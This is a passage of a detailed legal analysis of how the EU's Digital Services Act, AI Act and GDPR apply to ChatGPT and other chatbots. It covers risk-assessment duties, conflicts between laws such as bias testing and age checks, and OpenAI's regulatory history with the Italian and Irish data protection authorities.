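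The fifteen-month delay came from the DSA's own definition, not from overlap with the AI Act or the GDPR. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) makes a similar point about recent designations generally. The first designations were easy because they covered ordinary social networks and search engines, but the Commission is now applying fixed definitions to services that have changed a lot since lawmakers wrote the definitions. Overlap could help during such a delay, because data protection and consumer authorities can act without first knowing whether a chatbot is a search engine.

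### Chats that do not search the web

The 159.1 million people in OpenAI's count used ChatGPT's search feature, but many conversations never use it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for only 46% of queries. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so users may not notice whether it has.

If the chatbot had answered the 14-year-old's question about losing weight quickly by looking up diet websites and turning them into a fasting plan, the DSA's risk duties would clearly cover the answer. If it had written the same plan from its training, the company could argue that they didn't, even though she would end up in hospital either way.

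Stan cites a Politico report that the designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could do more damage there. OpenAI's carefully worded response to the designation, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, mentions only the search feature: "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". According to the news service MLex, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

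The best argument for including chat comes from Article 34(1), which requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that chat is such a system. The Commission also said in its announcement that it can investigate the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". There is also a practical reason to include chat, since it shares an interface with search and a single conversation can move between the two, so an auditor would struggle to examine one without the other.

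Earlier designations make the argument less certain. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. It designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million users. OpenAI could argue that if these designations exclude private messages, a designation based on search should exclude private chats too. But OpenAI's model writes half of every ChatGPT conversation, whereas people write the messages on WhatsApp, so OpenAI has far more control over what is said. That seems a good reason to make it assess the risks, but it is also why chat looks so little like an intermediary service.

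Vermeulen and Lemoine's fallback argument is that even if chat is not a related system, Article 34 lets regulators examine how OpenAI trains the model and how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources, because both affect what people see when they search. That would help with election misinformation but do less to protect a teenager who confides in the chatbot every night and never triggers a search.

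The Commission will probably treat at least some chat as covered, since its announcement called the whole product a hybrid service. OpenAI has reasons to prefer a narrower reading. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year, and the cost would presumably rise with the number of features OpenAI has to assess. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how much of the product it considers covered, and a court may eventually have to decide whether that reading is correct.

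### Chatbots below the threshold

Articles 34 and 35 bind designated services only, as the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the joint body of the national coordinators, confirmed in its second yearly report on systemic risks. What applies to other chatbots depends on how people use them:

- A chatbot that searches the web and has 20 million monthly users is probably a search engine with only the DSA's general duties, such as clear terms of use.
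- A chatbot that never searches the web may fall outside the DSA altogether, however many people use it.
- A chatbot inside a designated service should appear in that service's risk assessment, though X left its chatbot Grok out of its risk reports.

Whether a chatbot reaches the threshold of 45 million monthly users also depends on how the company counts them. Under Article 3(q), a search engine's users are people who submit a query and then see information that the service has "indexed". If a chatbot has 60 million monthly users and only 40 million of them trigger a web search, counting only those 40 million keeps it below the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone, because they see a model that answers from its training as doing much the same job as an index. That stretches the word "indexed" quite far. The companies also supply the figures themselves, and PPC Land notes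 that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the companies' method.

A separate DSA rule that protects children may also miss chatbots. Article 28 requires online platforms accessible to minors, not only very large ones, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The article does not mention search engines, so even ChatGPT owes this duty only if some part of it, such as custom GPTs, is a platform. In September 2025, Figueiredo and Brandstätter wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that the DSA had left standalone chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone". ChatGPT is now partly out of that zone, but smaller services remain in it, including many of the companion chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

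A chatbot with fewer than 45 million users can still be dangerous. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots raise risks as EU urged to enforce DSA rules* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, prompted ten leading chatbots about violent acts, and that eight gave harmful information or encouraged violence. Whether a chatbot answers such prompts depends on its safeguards, which may well be worse at a small company.

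The AI Act's bans and transparency rules apply to smaller chatbots, as do the GDPR and consumer law, but these laws mostly let an authority step in after something has gone wrong. The closest they come to an advance check is the GDPR's impact assessment, which covers risks from the use of personal data and would not obviously catch bad dieting advice. Bassini welcomed ChatGPT's designation partly because no other law had required a company to assess and reduce systemic risks in the application itself. The Commission can now demand changes to ChatGPT, but not to a chatbot with 20 million users. Bassini thinks these changes could include emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

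### How the AI Act defers to the DSA

Once the DSA covers a chatbot, it partly displaces the AI Act. Under recital 118, models embedded in designated services are presumed to meet the AI Act's "corresponding" duties, unless significant systemic risks outside the DSA "emerge and are identified in such models". The German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces the exact wording on its website.

The word "corresponding" limits the presumption to AI Act duties that have a counterpart in the DSA, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The duties to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft have no counterpart there, so a company should still have to perform them in full.

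The exception is harder to apply because it takes effect only after someone identifies a risk, and people usually identify such risks by doing the assessment that the recital presumes the company has already done. The AI Office could test the model itself, or a researcher or a victim might discover the problem. If none of them does, the presumption stands even if the risk is real.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that also postponed the high-risk rules, takes the same approach further. Under its recital 32, the DSA's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a designated service or is itself one. The latter case matters for ChatGPT because it is itself the search engine. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

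This order spares the company from writing two versions of one assessment, and the DSA may be the better law for some of the risks. Abiri's *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that generative AI, like search engines and social networks before it, shapes what people read and believe. In his view, the AI Act is good at preventing measurable harms but poorly suited to protecting public debate, which the DSA addresses directly.

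The order also has drawbacks. The Commission's DSA staff "may" ask the AI Office for its opinion, but they don't have to. Unless the company agrees, neither can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. Suppose auditors working under the DSA find that ChatGPT often manipulates lonely users, which might breach the AI Act's bans. The AI Office could not build a case on the confidential parts of that audit without OpenAI's consent. It could ask OpenAI for the same facts, but it would need to know what to ask for. Companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, which helps if the published versions include the important findings.

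The same amendments give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, sole power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems that are designated services, so national authorities cannot enforce it against ChatGPT if the Commission does not. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will. The Commission also oversees ChatGPT's extra duties under the DSA. Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that trade threats from the United States could lead the Commission to weaken its DSA enforcement. If that happened with OpenAI, the same pressure could also weaken enforcement of the AI Act.

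Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, lists four risks that providers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

| Risk | DSA duties of very large services | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk |
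|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Listed | An example in recital 110 |
| Elections and public debate | Listed | An example in recital 110; the code adds harmful manipulation |
| Fundamental rights | Listed | Part of the legal definition |
| Minors' mental health | Listed | Not named; covered only if it fits the general definition |
| Biological weapons | Not named; could count as public security | Named in recital 110 and the code |
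| Cyberattacks | Not named; could count as public security | Named in recital 110 and the code |
| Loss of human control over AI | Not named | Named in recital 110 and the code |

Deference does little harm in the first three rows, because both laws address the risk and the DSA does so explicitly. The fourth and fifth rows are better tests of whether deference leaves a gap.

### Harm to minors' mental health

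Under the DSA, OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT affects minors and people's mental well-being. It must then take measures against the risks it finds, and Article 35 lists age checks and parental controls among the possible measures. The European Board for Digital Services has already noted concerns about chatbots' effects on minors' mental well-being, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseen.

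An independent auditor checks the work first, though Olaizola Rosenblat points out that companies choose their own auditors. The Commission can then investigate, and vetted researchers can request data to see whether the measures are adequate. On paper, these checks are much stronger than anything in the AI Act's model rules, so it makes sense for the AI Act to defer.

This protection depends on whether the DSA covers ordinary chat. If it doesn't, the exception in recital 118 should apply, because the DSA would not cover the risk. But the exception only restores the AI Act's own duties, which fit this harm poorly because the harm does not depend on advanced capabilities.

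The AI Office could still use the ban on exploiting children's vulnerability, but it would normally need a pattern of cases, and by then some children would already have been harmed. Data protection and consumer authorities could act sooner if the same conduct broke the laws they enforce. For minors, settling whether the DSA covers chat therefore matters far more than rewording recital 118. If the DSA does cover chat, the law has no gap here from January 2027, and the remaining risk is that the Commission doesn't check OpenAI's work in time.

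### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen. If the model is one with systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce the danger under Article 55 of the AI Act, and the AI Office can run its own tests to check the provider's work.

The DSA is a poor substitute because it requires risk assessments only once a year and before critical new features. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that AI services change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them under the DSA. It isn't clear that replacing the model behind an existing chatbot would always trigger a new assessment. Regulators also can't learn from an assessment of ChatGPT what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model after removing its safeguards.

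The exception in recital 118 may not apply to this case, although it seems written for it. The exception is limited to risks "not covered" by the DSA, and Lorente and Gardhouse discuss help with biological threats under the DSA's heading of public security. This is a natural reading, which they use to show that ChatGPT's risks are as serious as those of other designated services. But if the DSA does cover the risk, the exception fails, and the AI Act's duty would be presumed fulfilled for a danger that auditors used to social networks and search engines are badly placed to judge.

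For ChatGPT, this problem is mostly theoretical. A recital cannot cancel Article 55, which contains no exemption for models in designated services. The "first point of entry" rule applies to AI systems, and the Commission keeps its separate powers over models. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other businesses, and an assessment of ChatGPT covers little of what those customers might do with them. The AI Office can therefore insist on a full evaluation of the model whatever happens under the DSA. It is less clear that the Office has enough specialists to judge one. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission should give the Office adequate staff and technical resources, but the normal budget process determines the amount.

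The presumption could do more harm if a company, such as a social network, trains a very capable model and uses it only in its own app. All the model's users would then be inside a designated service, and the company could argue that its DSA assessment is enough. The AI Office could rely on Article 55 to reject that argument, but if it accepted the presumption, it would have to find the danger on its own before it could ask for the tests meant to reveal it.

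## When one legal duty makes another harder to meet

Companies often complain that two laws impose conflicting duties on them. If they are right, one law may prohibit a safety measure that another calls for, and users lose the protection.

The "without prejudice" clauses do not settle such cases. Normally a later, more specific law prevails over an older, general one, so the AI Act and the DSA would prevail over the GDPR. Wünschelbaum points out in *Without Prejudice to What* that the clauses prevent this but do not explain how either law can apply to the same data as the GDPR. Wünschelbaum argues that other laws can help define the GDPR's open terms. For example, whether a company has a "legitimate" interest in using someone's data depends partly on what other laws require of the company.

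### Three kinds of conflict

This works for some alleged conflicts but not for all of them. They come in three kinds:

- Contradiction: no design of the product lets the company meet both duties, so only a change in the law or an official exemption can help.
- Tension: the obvious way of meeting one duty breaks the other, but a more careful design can meet both.
- Uncertainty: the company could probably meet both duties if it knew what they required, but no court or authority has made that clear.

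Two legal duties contradict each other when even a company with unlimited money and lawyers could not meet both, and are in tension when meeting both is difficult but possible. Guidance can't fix a contradiction. Changing the law to fix a tension may remove protection that good engineering would have kept.

| Case | Duty | Harm if it gives way | Competing duty | Harm if it gives way | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
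| Bias testing | Find and correct bias (AI Act) | Nobody notices discrimination | Avoid using sensitive data (GDPR) | Sensitive data leak or get misused | Tension |
| Safety logs | Record what the system did (AI Act) | Investigators can't reconstruct an accident | Keep little data and delete it (GDPR) | Private conversations leak | Tension |
| Age checks | Protect minors (DSA) | Children get the adult service | Collect little data (GDPR) | Adults' identity documents leak | Tension |
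| Erasure from models | Correct or erase personal data (GDPR) | False accusations continue | Evaluate the model's risks (AI Act) | A changed model reaches users untested | Mainly uncertainty |
| Sensitive data in users' posts | Check posts before publication (GDPR) | Intimate data spread before anyone removes them | Respect the limits on monitoring (DSA) | Hosts block lawful speech | Uncertainty |
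| Tests for child abuse imagery | Prevent a model from producing it (AI Act) | Offenders use an unsafe model | Do not create it (criminal law) | Testers create illegal images, or offenders pose as testers | Contradiction where testers have no legal defence |

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 qualified applicants, 1,000 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. The tool wrongly rejects 200 of those 1,000 people and 900 of the other 9,000. The overall error rate is 11%, which doesn't look alarming. Only someone who knows the applicants' ethnicity can see that the rate is 20% for the minority and 10% for everyone else.

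Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the tool's provider will have to look for such bias and correct it. But ethnicity counts as sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so the provider needs an exemption to use it. The AI Act originally gave an exemption only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to professional users of those systems, and to providers and professional users of all other AI systems and models. Sensitive data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

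1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
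6. The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not work.

The Commission's draft required only that the data be "necessary" for high-risk systems. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity, and they did. The two bodies supported a wider exemption in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than testing for it does.

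This puts the two laws in tension over bias testing, but a company that plans its tests around the six conditions can obey both. To test a chatbot, the company may not need sensitive data about real people, because it can give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the answers. This works less well if the bias depends on how people write, since invented messages may not capture a real dialect.

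Two of the conditions could still weaken the tests. An outside auditor is probably an "other party" and so may be unable to examine the underlying data, though the company could run the auditor's test itself and share the totals. Bias can also return in the next version of a model, after the company has deleted the data it used to find the problem. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, thinks "the balance isn't quite right yet".

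Outside the high-risk category, Article 4a permits bias testing but doesn't require it. In these cases, a prohibition hindered voluntary safety work but didn't conflict with another legal duty. Lawmakers have removed much of that obstacle, but a company that doesn't want to know whether its chatbot is biased can still choose not to test it.

### Keeping logs for safety investigations

After the girl in the earlier example went to hospital, investigators would need records of conversations to find out how many other children had received the same fasting plan. Those records would also contain other people's illnesses, affairs and political opinions, which is why the GDPR requires companies to keep no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

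The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Providers of models with systemic risk must already document serious incidents. Graux and colleagues describe the logging duties in the AI Act and the GDPR as redundant, but the duties are also in tension over what the logs contain and how long companies keep them.

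The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, similarly concluded from the EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines on the DSA that users keep their right to erasure, and that a company making an exception to preserve evidence must document it and show that it is lawful and necessary.

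A company could sensibly record the time, the model version and any safety warnings for every conversation, but keep the full text only when a safety filter or a user flags the conversation. Investigators, however, most need the conversations that the filter missed. Suppose the filter catches 800 of 1,000 dangerous conversations, and the company also keeps a random 1% of unflagged conversations. The sample will contain about two of the 200 that the filter missed. That may be enough to show that the filter misses some dangerous conversations, but not to estimate well how many. A larger sample would help investigators, but it would also expose more people's private information.

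A blanket preservation order can make two legal duties impossible to meet at once. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. If the order covered a conversation that a European user had a valid right to have erased, OpenAI could not comply with the order and honour that right. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Repealing the EU's AI Act would not have prevented this conflict, because the duty to preserve came from a US court.

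### Checking ages without identifying everyone

Article 28 of the DSA imposes a general duty on platforms to protect minors and bans them from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. But a company that checks every user's passport to identify minors creates a valuable target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

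In practice, it is hard for companies to give children a safer service without knowing which users are children, so a clash remains possible even though Article 28(3) does not require companies to process extra personal data to find out. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on minors therefore discuss age checks at length, and DSA Observatory's *The Commission’s approach to age assurance* calls the subject one of the thorniest in them. Tech Policy Press notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission uses them as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" when it judges compliance. The EDPB (2025) called the draft's recommendations "very clear and practical", so it and the Commission are less opposed on this than one might expect from the two laws.

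The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) partly settle when companies can use personal data to protect minors. Companies can rely on Article 28 of the DSA as a legal basis if they can show that the use is necessary and proportionate. They should avoid methods that identify users unambiguously, and they should not permanently store anyone's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 alone.

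Companies and others raised a good objection to the rule on storage. They told the EDPB that without storing a child's age, they could not adjust the service as the child grew up. A company that deletes every result also has to repeat the check, so it may collect more data. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) kept the general rule but responded that storage may be justified on a legal basis outside the DSA.

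Taylor Wessing's summary of an earlier EDPB statement lists three main ways of checking age: users declare their age, the company estimates it, or someone verifies it. Declaration collects little data, but users can easily lie. Estimation needs no passport, but a company that estimates age from the way people write to a chatbot has to analyse adults' conversations too.

A chatbot company can check that a user is an adult without learning their name or date of birth. A trusted organisation that already knows the date of birth can put a proof on the user's phone that reveals only that the person is over 18, and the company checks that proof. If the system is built well, the trusted organisation does not learn which service asked. Engineers can therefore resolve much of the tension between age checks and privacy, although they can't stop a parent from lending a child an unlocked phone.

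Article 28 may not cover chatbots. If it doesn't, OpenAI would need to base age checks for ChatGPT on its duty to reduce risks under Article 35 or on its legitimate interests. The provider of a small chatbot outside both articles would need to find a legal basis elsewhere in the GDPR. That chatbot may pose the same risk to children, but its provider may have less legal support for checking their ages.

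### Correcting or erasing data in a model

The earlier example, in which a chatbot falsely said that a teacher had a conviction for assault, resembles a real case. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and it invented a story that he had murdered his children.

A company normally has one month to respond to a request for correction or erasure and can take two more if the request is complex. An employee can correct an ordinary database by finding the entry and changing it, but a language model has no such entry. Its "weights" are billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts text well, and each number affects many different answers. A false claim in the model's output may not have been in the training data, because a model can invent claims by combining patterns.

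The company has three options, none of them very good:

- Retrain the model without the teacher's data. This removes what the model learned from those data, but it can take months, and the new model may still invent an accusation.
- Adjust the existing weights to suppress the claim, a technique called "machine unlearning". This is faster, but a differently worded question may bring the claim back, and the adjustment may change unrelated answers.
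- Filter the chatbot's output. This works quickly, but the model stays as it was, and a filter based on a name can also block answers about other people with that name. The company must also keep a list of the names it blocks.

The AI Act makes the first two options harder for a model with systemic risk, because changing the weights may alter behaviour that the company has already tested to comply with the Act. A company with a thousand erasure requests a month could not retrain and retest the model a thousand times. It could instead filter the output immediately and deal with the underlying data for all the requests in the next training run.

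It is uncertain whether that is enough. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data. But that December, the EDPB issued an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. If Hamburg is right, the teacher can challenge the chatbot's output but not the weights. If the weights do contain the teacher's data, a filter may block the output without erasing the data. Graux and colleagues also found it unclear how companies should handle access, correction and erasure once personal data are inside a model.

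Keeping data out of a model is easier than removing it after training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July as a draft for consultation, recommend that developers set precise collection criteria, filter out some categories of data and exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. To improve accuracy, developers should choose reliable sources, record when they collected the data and validate them before training. These measures should reduce erasure requests, but they do less to prevent claims that the model makes up.

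In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator published its own expectations for generative AI developers, including on people's rights. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, found that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data.

Li and colleagues warn against treating accuracy as a complete solution. People may trust a chatbot more as it makes fewer mistakes, and so be less likely to question the ones that remain. If a chatbot is right 99 times out of 100, the teacher's employer has more reason to believe its false claim that the teacher was convicted than if it is right half the time. A quick way to correct errors therefore remains important even as models improve.

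### Sensitive data in what users publish

In 2018, someone used a Romanian online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, the site's operator, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

Russmedia had done well by the usual standards for hosts. Under EU rules that are now in the DSA, a host is not liable for users' illegal content if it doesn't know about the content and removes it quickly after learning of it. Member states also may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users post.

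The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled against Russmedia's position in December 2025, in *X v Russmedia Digital* (C-492/23). It held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning that it shared in deciding why and how to use them. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy and distribute them. A marketplace in this position must do three things before publication:

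1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person whom the data describe.
3. If not, refuse the advertisement, unless the advertiser shows that this person gave explicit consent or that another exemption in Article 9 applies.

The marketplace must also take security measures to prevent other websites from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully.

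The Court held that Russmedia could not use the limits on host liability to escape its own duties under the GDPR. It also rejected the argument that these checks amount to general monitoring. Legally, Russmedia has to check its own use of personal data, while the host rules concern liability for what users do. In practice this distinction is much less clear, because a site has to examine every advertisement to find the ones with sensitive data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, had recommended the opposite result, which would not have required the marketplace to check the content of advertisements in advance.

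Still, the company does not face a contradiction, because the ban on general monitoring restricts what authorities and member states can demand, and a company that scans advertisements does not break it. The EDPB has also confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they voluntarily look for illegal content. However, a filter can't recognise sensitive data without processing them, and one respondent to the EDPB's consultation warned that applying Article 9 strictly to data that companies process incidentally could hinder the removal of illegal content.

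The main uncertainty is how broadly the ruling applies. It concerned classified advertisements on a site whose terms gave the operator broad rights. Many other hosts have similar terms, but a social network with millions of posts a day would find it much harder to check who appears in each one. A strict reading could lead such a network to block a man's post about caring for his brother with HIV, or to demand identification from people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

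For chatbots, *Russmedia* matters most where users publish something through the service. Suppose a man builds a custom GPT that imitates his former girlfriend and includes details of her sex life, then offers it to everyone. If the ruling applies, OpenAI would have to check the custom GPT before publishing it, and quick removal afterwards would not be enough. This would close a gap in the woman's protection, since people could copy the material before she learned that it existed.

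### Testing whether a model produces child abuse imagery

The closest thing to a true contradiction comes from the AI Act's new ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, adequate safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent this output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The most direct way to test the safeguards is to try hard to make the model produce the material, but a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image.

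The amending regulation offers a partial solution. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which under recital 13 can include red-teaming (adversarial testing). However, the AI Act does not create this defence, so the exception does not help testers in member states whose criminal law has no suitable one. A large company may be able to test in another country, but a small developer or a university laboratory may not.

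Developers can reduce the risk without making illegal images. They can compare training images with databases of known abuse material and remove the matches. They can test separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and realistic images of children, since a model that does both may be able to combine them. They can also try to block dangerous requests before the model generates anything. None of these methods reliably shows what a determined offender could get the model to produce. This limitation matters most for models whose weights the public can download, because the developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a problem.

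In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved AI developers and child protection organisations test models without committing an offence. Exempting everyone who claims to be testing would be dangerous, because offenders could use the same excuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, supported the plan. It had seen reports of AI-generated abuse material rise from 199 to 426 in a year.

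At the start of 2026, the bill was still in the House of Lords. The amendment lets ministers create the testing defence through regulations, so passing the bill does not by itself protect any tester. Ministers must also set the conditions, such as how testers store and destroy any images they produce. Those conditions will determine whether independent researchers can take part or developers mostly check their own models.

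### What the official guidance settles

The EDPB adopted the final DSA guidelines on 17 September 2026, a year after the draft. It had received 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. The guidelines confirm that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them compatibly. They also settle several practical questions besides age checks:

- People who report illegal content should not have to identify themselves unless it is strictly necessary.
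- When users choose a feed that is not based on profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile them.
- If a very large service finds systemic risks under the DSA, it will probably also need a data protection impact assessment.
- Data protection authorities and DSA enforcers must consult each other when a case touches on the other's law.

The EDPB will deal separately with researchers' access to data under Article 40 of the DSA. That delay matters for safety because outside researchers may need sensitive conversations to find out whether a chatbot harms its users. The guidelines also leave some doubt over when a recommendation counts as an automated "decision" with extra protection under the GDPR, saying only that this "cannot be excluded", notably where the consequences for someone are serious.

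In *Interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the EDPB acknowledged that its guidelines interpret only the GDPR and leave the DSA to that law's enforcers and the courts. Some respondents thought the EDPB had not worked closely enough with the European Board for Digital Services. The two bodies met, and the EDPB added more detail on recommendation systems.

For the AI Act, the EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines, which should in principle make both sets of enforcers follow the same reading. They have taken longer than planned:

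- In November 2025, the EDPS expected them by early 2026, according to Andrews, in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*.
- In March 2026, an EU official expected a draft for consultation within months and said it would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*.
- When Parliament approved the amendments, Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

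Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, published on 3 December 2026, does not list the guidelines among November's developments. Roccia reports that they will cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also reduce duplication by letting companies combine the GDPR's impact assessment and the AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights in one document. For bias testing, companies most need to know when synthetic data are good enough and whether an outside auditor may see the real data. Until someone answers those questions, a cautious company has a reason to test less than Article 4a allows.

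## Forum shopping and the choice of a lead regulator

Joint guidelines can help authorities read the law in the same way, but it still matters to a company which of them handles its case, because authorities differ in staff, speed and willingness to fine large companies. Forum shopping means choosing where to be established, or where to complain, in order to get a favourable authority or court. Critics tend to use the term for three different things:

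- A company puts its EU headquarters in a country because it expects the regulator there to be lenient.
- A complainant picks the authority or the law that seems most likely to bring a result.
- A company opens an EU office for ordinary business reasons, and its regulator changes as a side effect.

A side effect is not forum shopping, even if it helps the company, because nobody sought it.

A company needs more than an address in the EU to get a lead authority under the GDPR. On 13 February 2024, the EDPB issued an opinion on what counts as a main establishment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, a head office in the EU qualifies only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. Lawyers interviewed by DataGuidance warned that a company that makes these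 decisions outside Europe may lose access to the one-stop-shop, and every national authority concerned could then act against it.

Complainants may go to the authority where they live, where they work or where the breach happened, but the lead authority normally gets the case anyway. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority about ChatGPT's inaccuracy, and the authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart. A year later, noyb supported the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. It directed that complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that OpenAI's Irish office did not really control the product, hoping that Norway's authority would keep the case.

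A complainant can also try a different law. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining an abuse of market power may consider whether the company complies with the GDPR. The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities, but it does not have to wait for them to bring their own case. The ruling is relevant to the enforcement tensions that Verfassungsblog (2025) describes.

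### What would show intent

The best evidence that a company chose a country for its lenient regulator would be internal messages or legal advice recommending the country for that reason. Outsiders rarely see such documents, so they have to look for behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. For example, the company might move to a country where it has no other business, bring the move forward after an investigation begins, or open an office whose staff make no decisions.

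A company's move is less likely to be forum shopping if it was planned before the investigation began, or if the country has low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, which would attract the company whatever the regulator was like. Google and Facebook chose Dublin for their European headquarters in the 2000s, long before the GDPR applied, so its one-stop-shop can't be the reason they went there, though it may be one reason they stay.

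### ChatGPT gets an Irish regulator

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without an office in the EU. It therefore had no lead authority, and each national authority could act for people in its own country.

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying users, potentially including 440 in Italy. OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, one day before incorporating its Irish subsidiary.

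Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts its concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on those data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made false statements about people.

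On 11 April, the Garante agreed to lift the block if OpenAI met nine conditions. These included a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, an age gate, and an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that spring, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Polish case began with a security researcher's complaint about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the EDPB set up a taskforce on 13 April so that the authorities could exchange information and agree on a common approach. The taskforce could not decide cases, and its report of May 2024 offered only preliminary views.

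The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment and so became its lead authority. The Garante carried on. On 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign for five breaches:

- failing to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante;
- failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before the launch;
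- giving people too little information;
- having no means of checking users' ages;
- failing to run the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The Garante treated these breaches as having ended before 15 February 2024. It sent the complaint about false statements to the Irish data protection authority because ChatGPT was still producing such statements.

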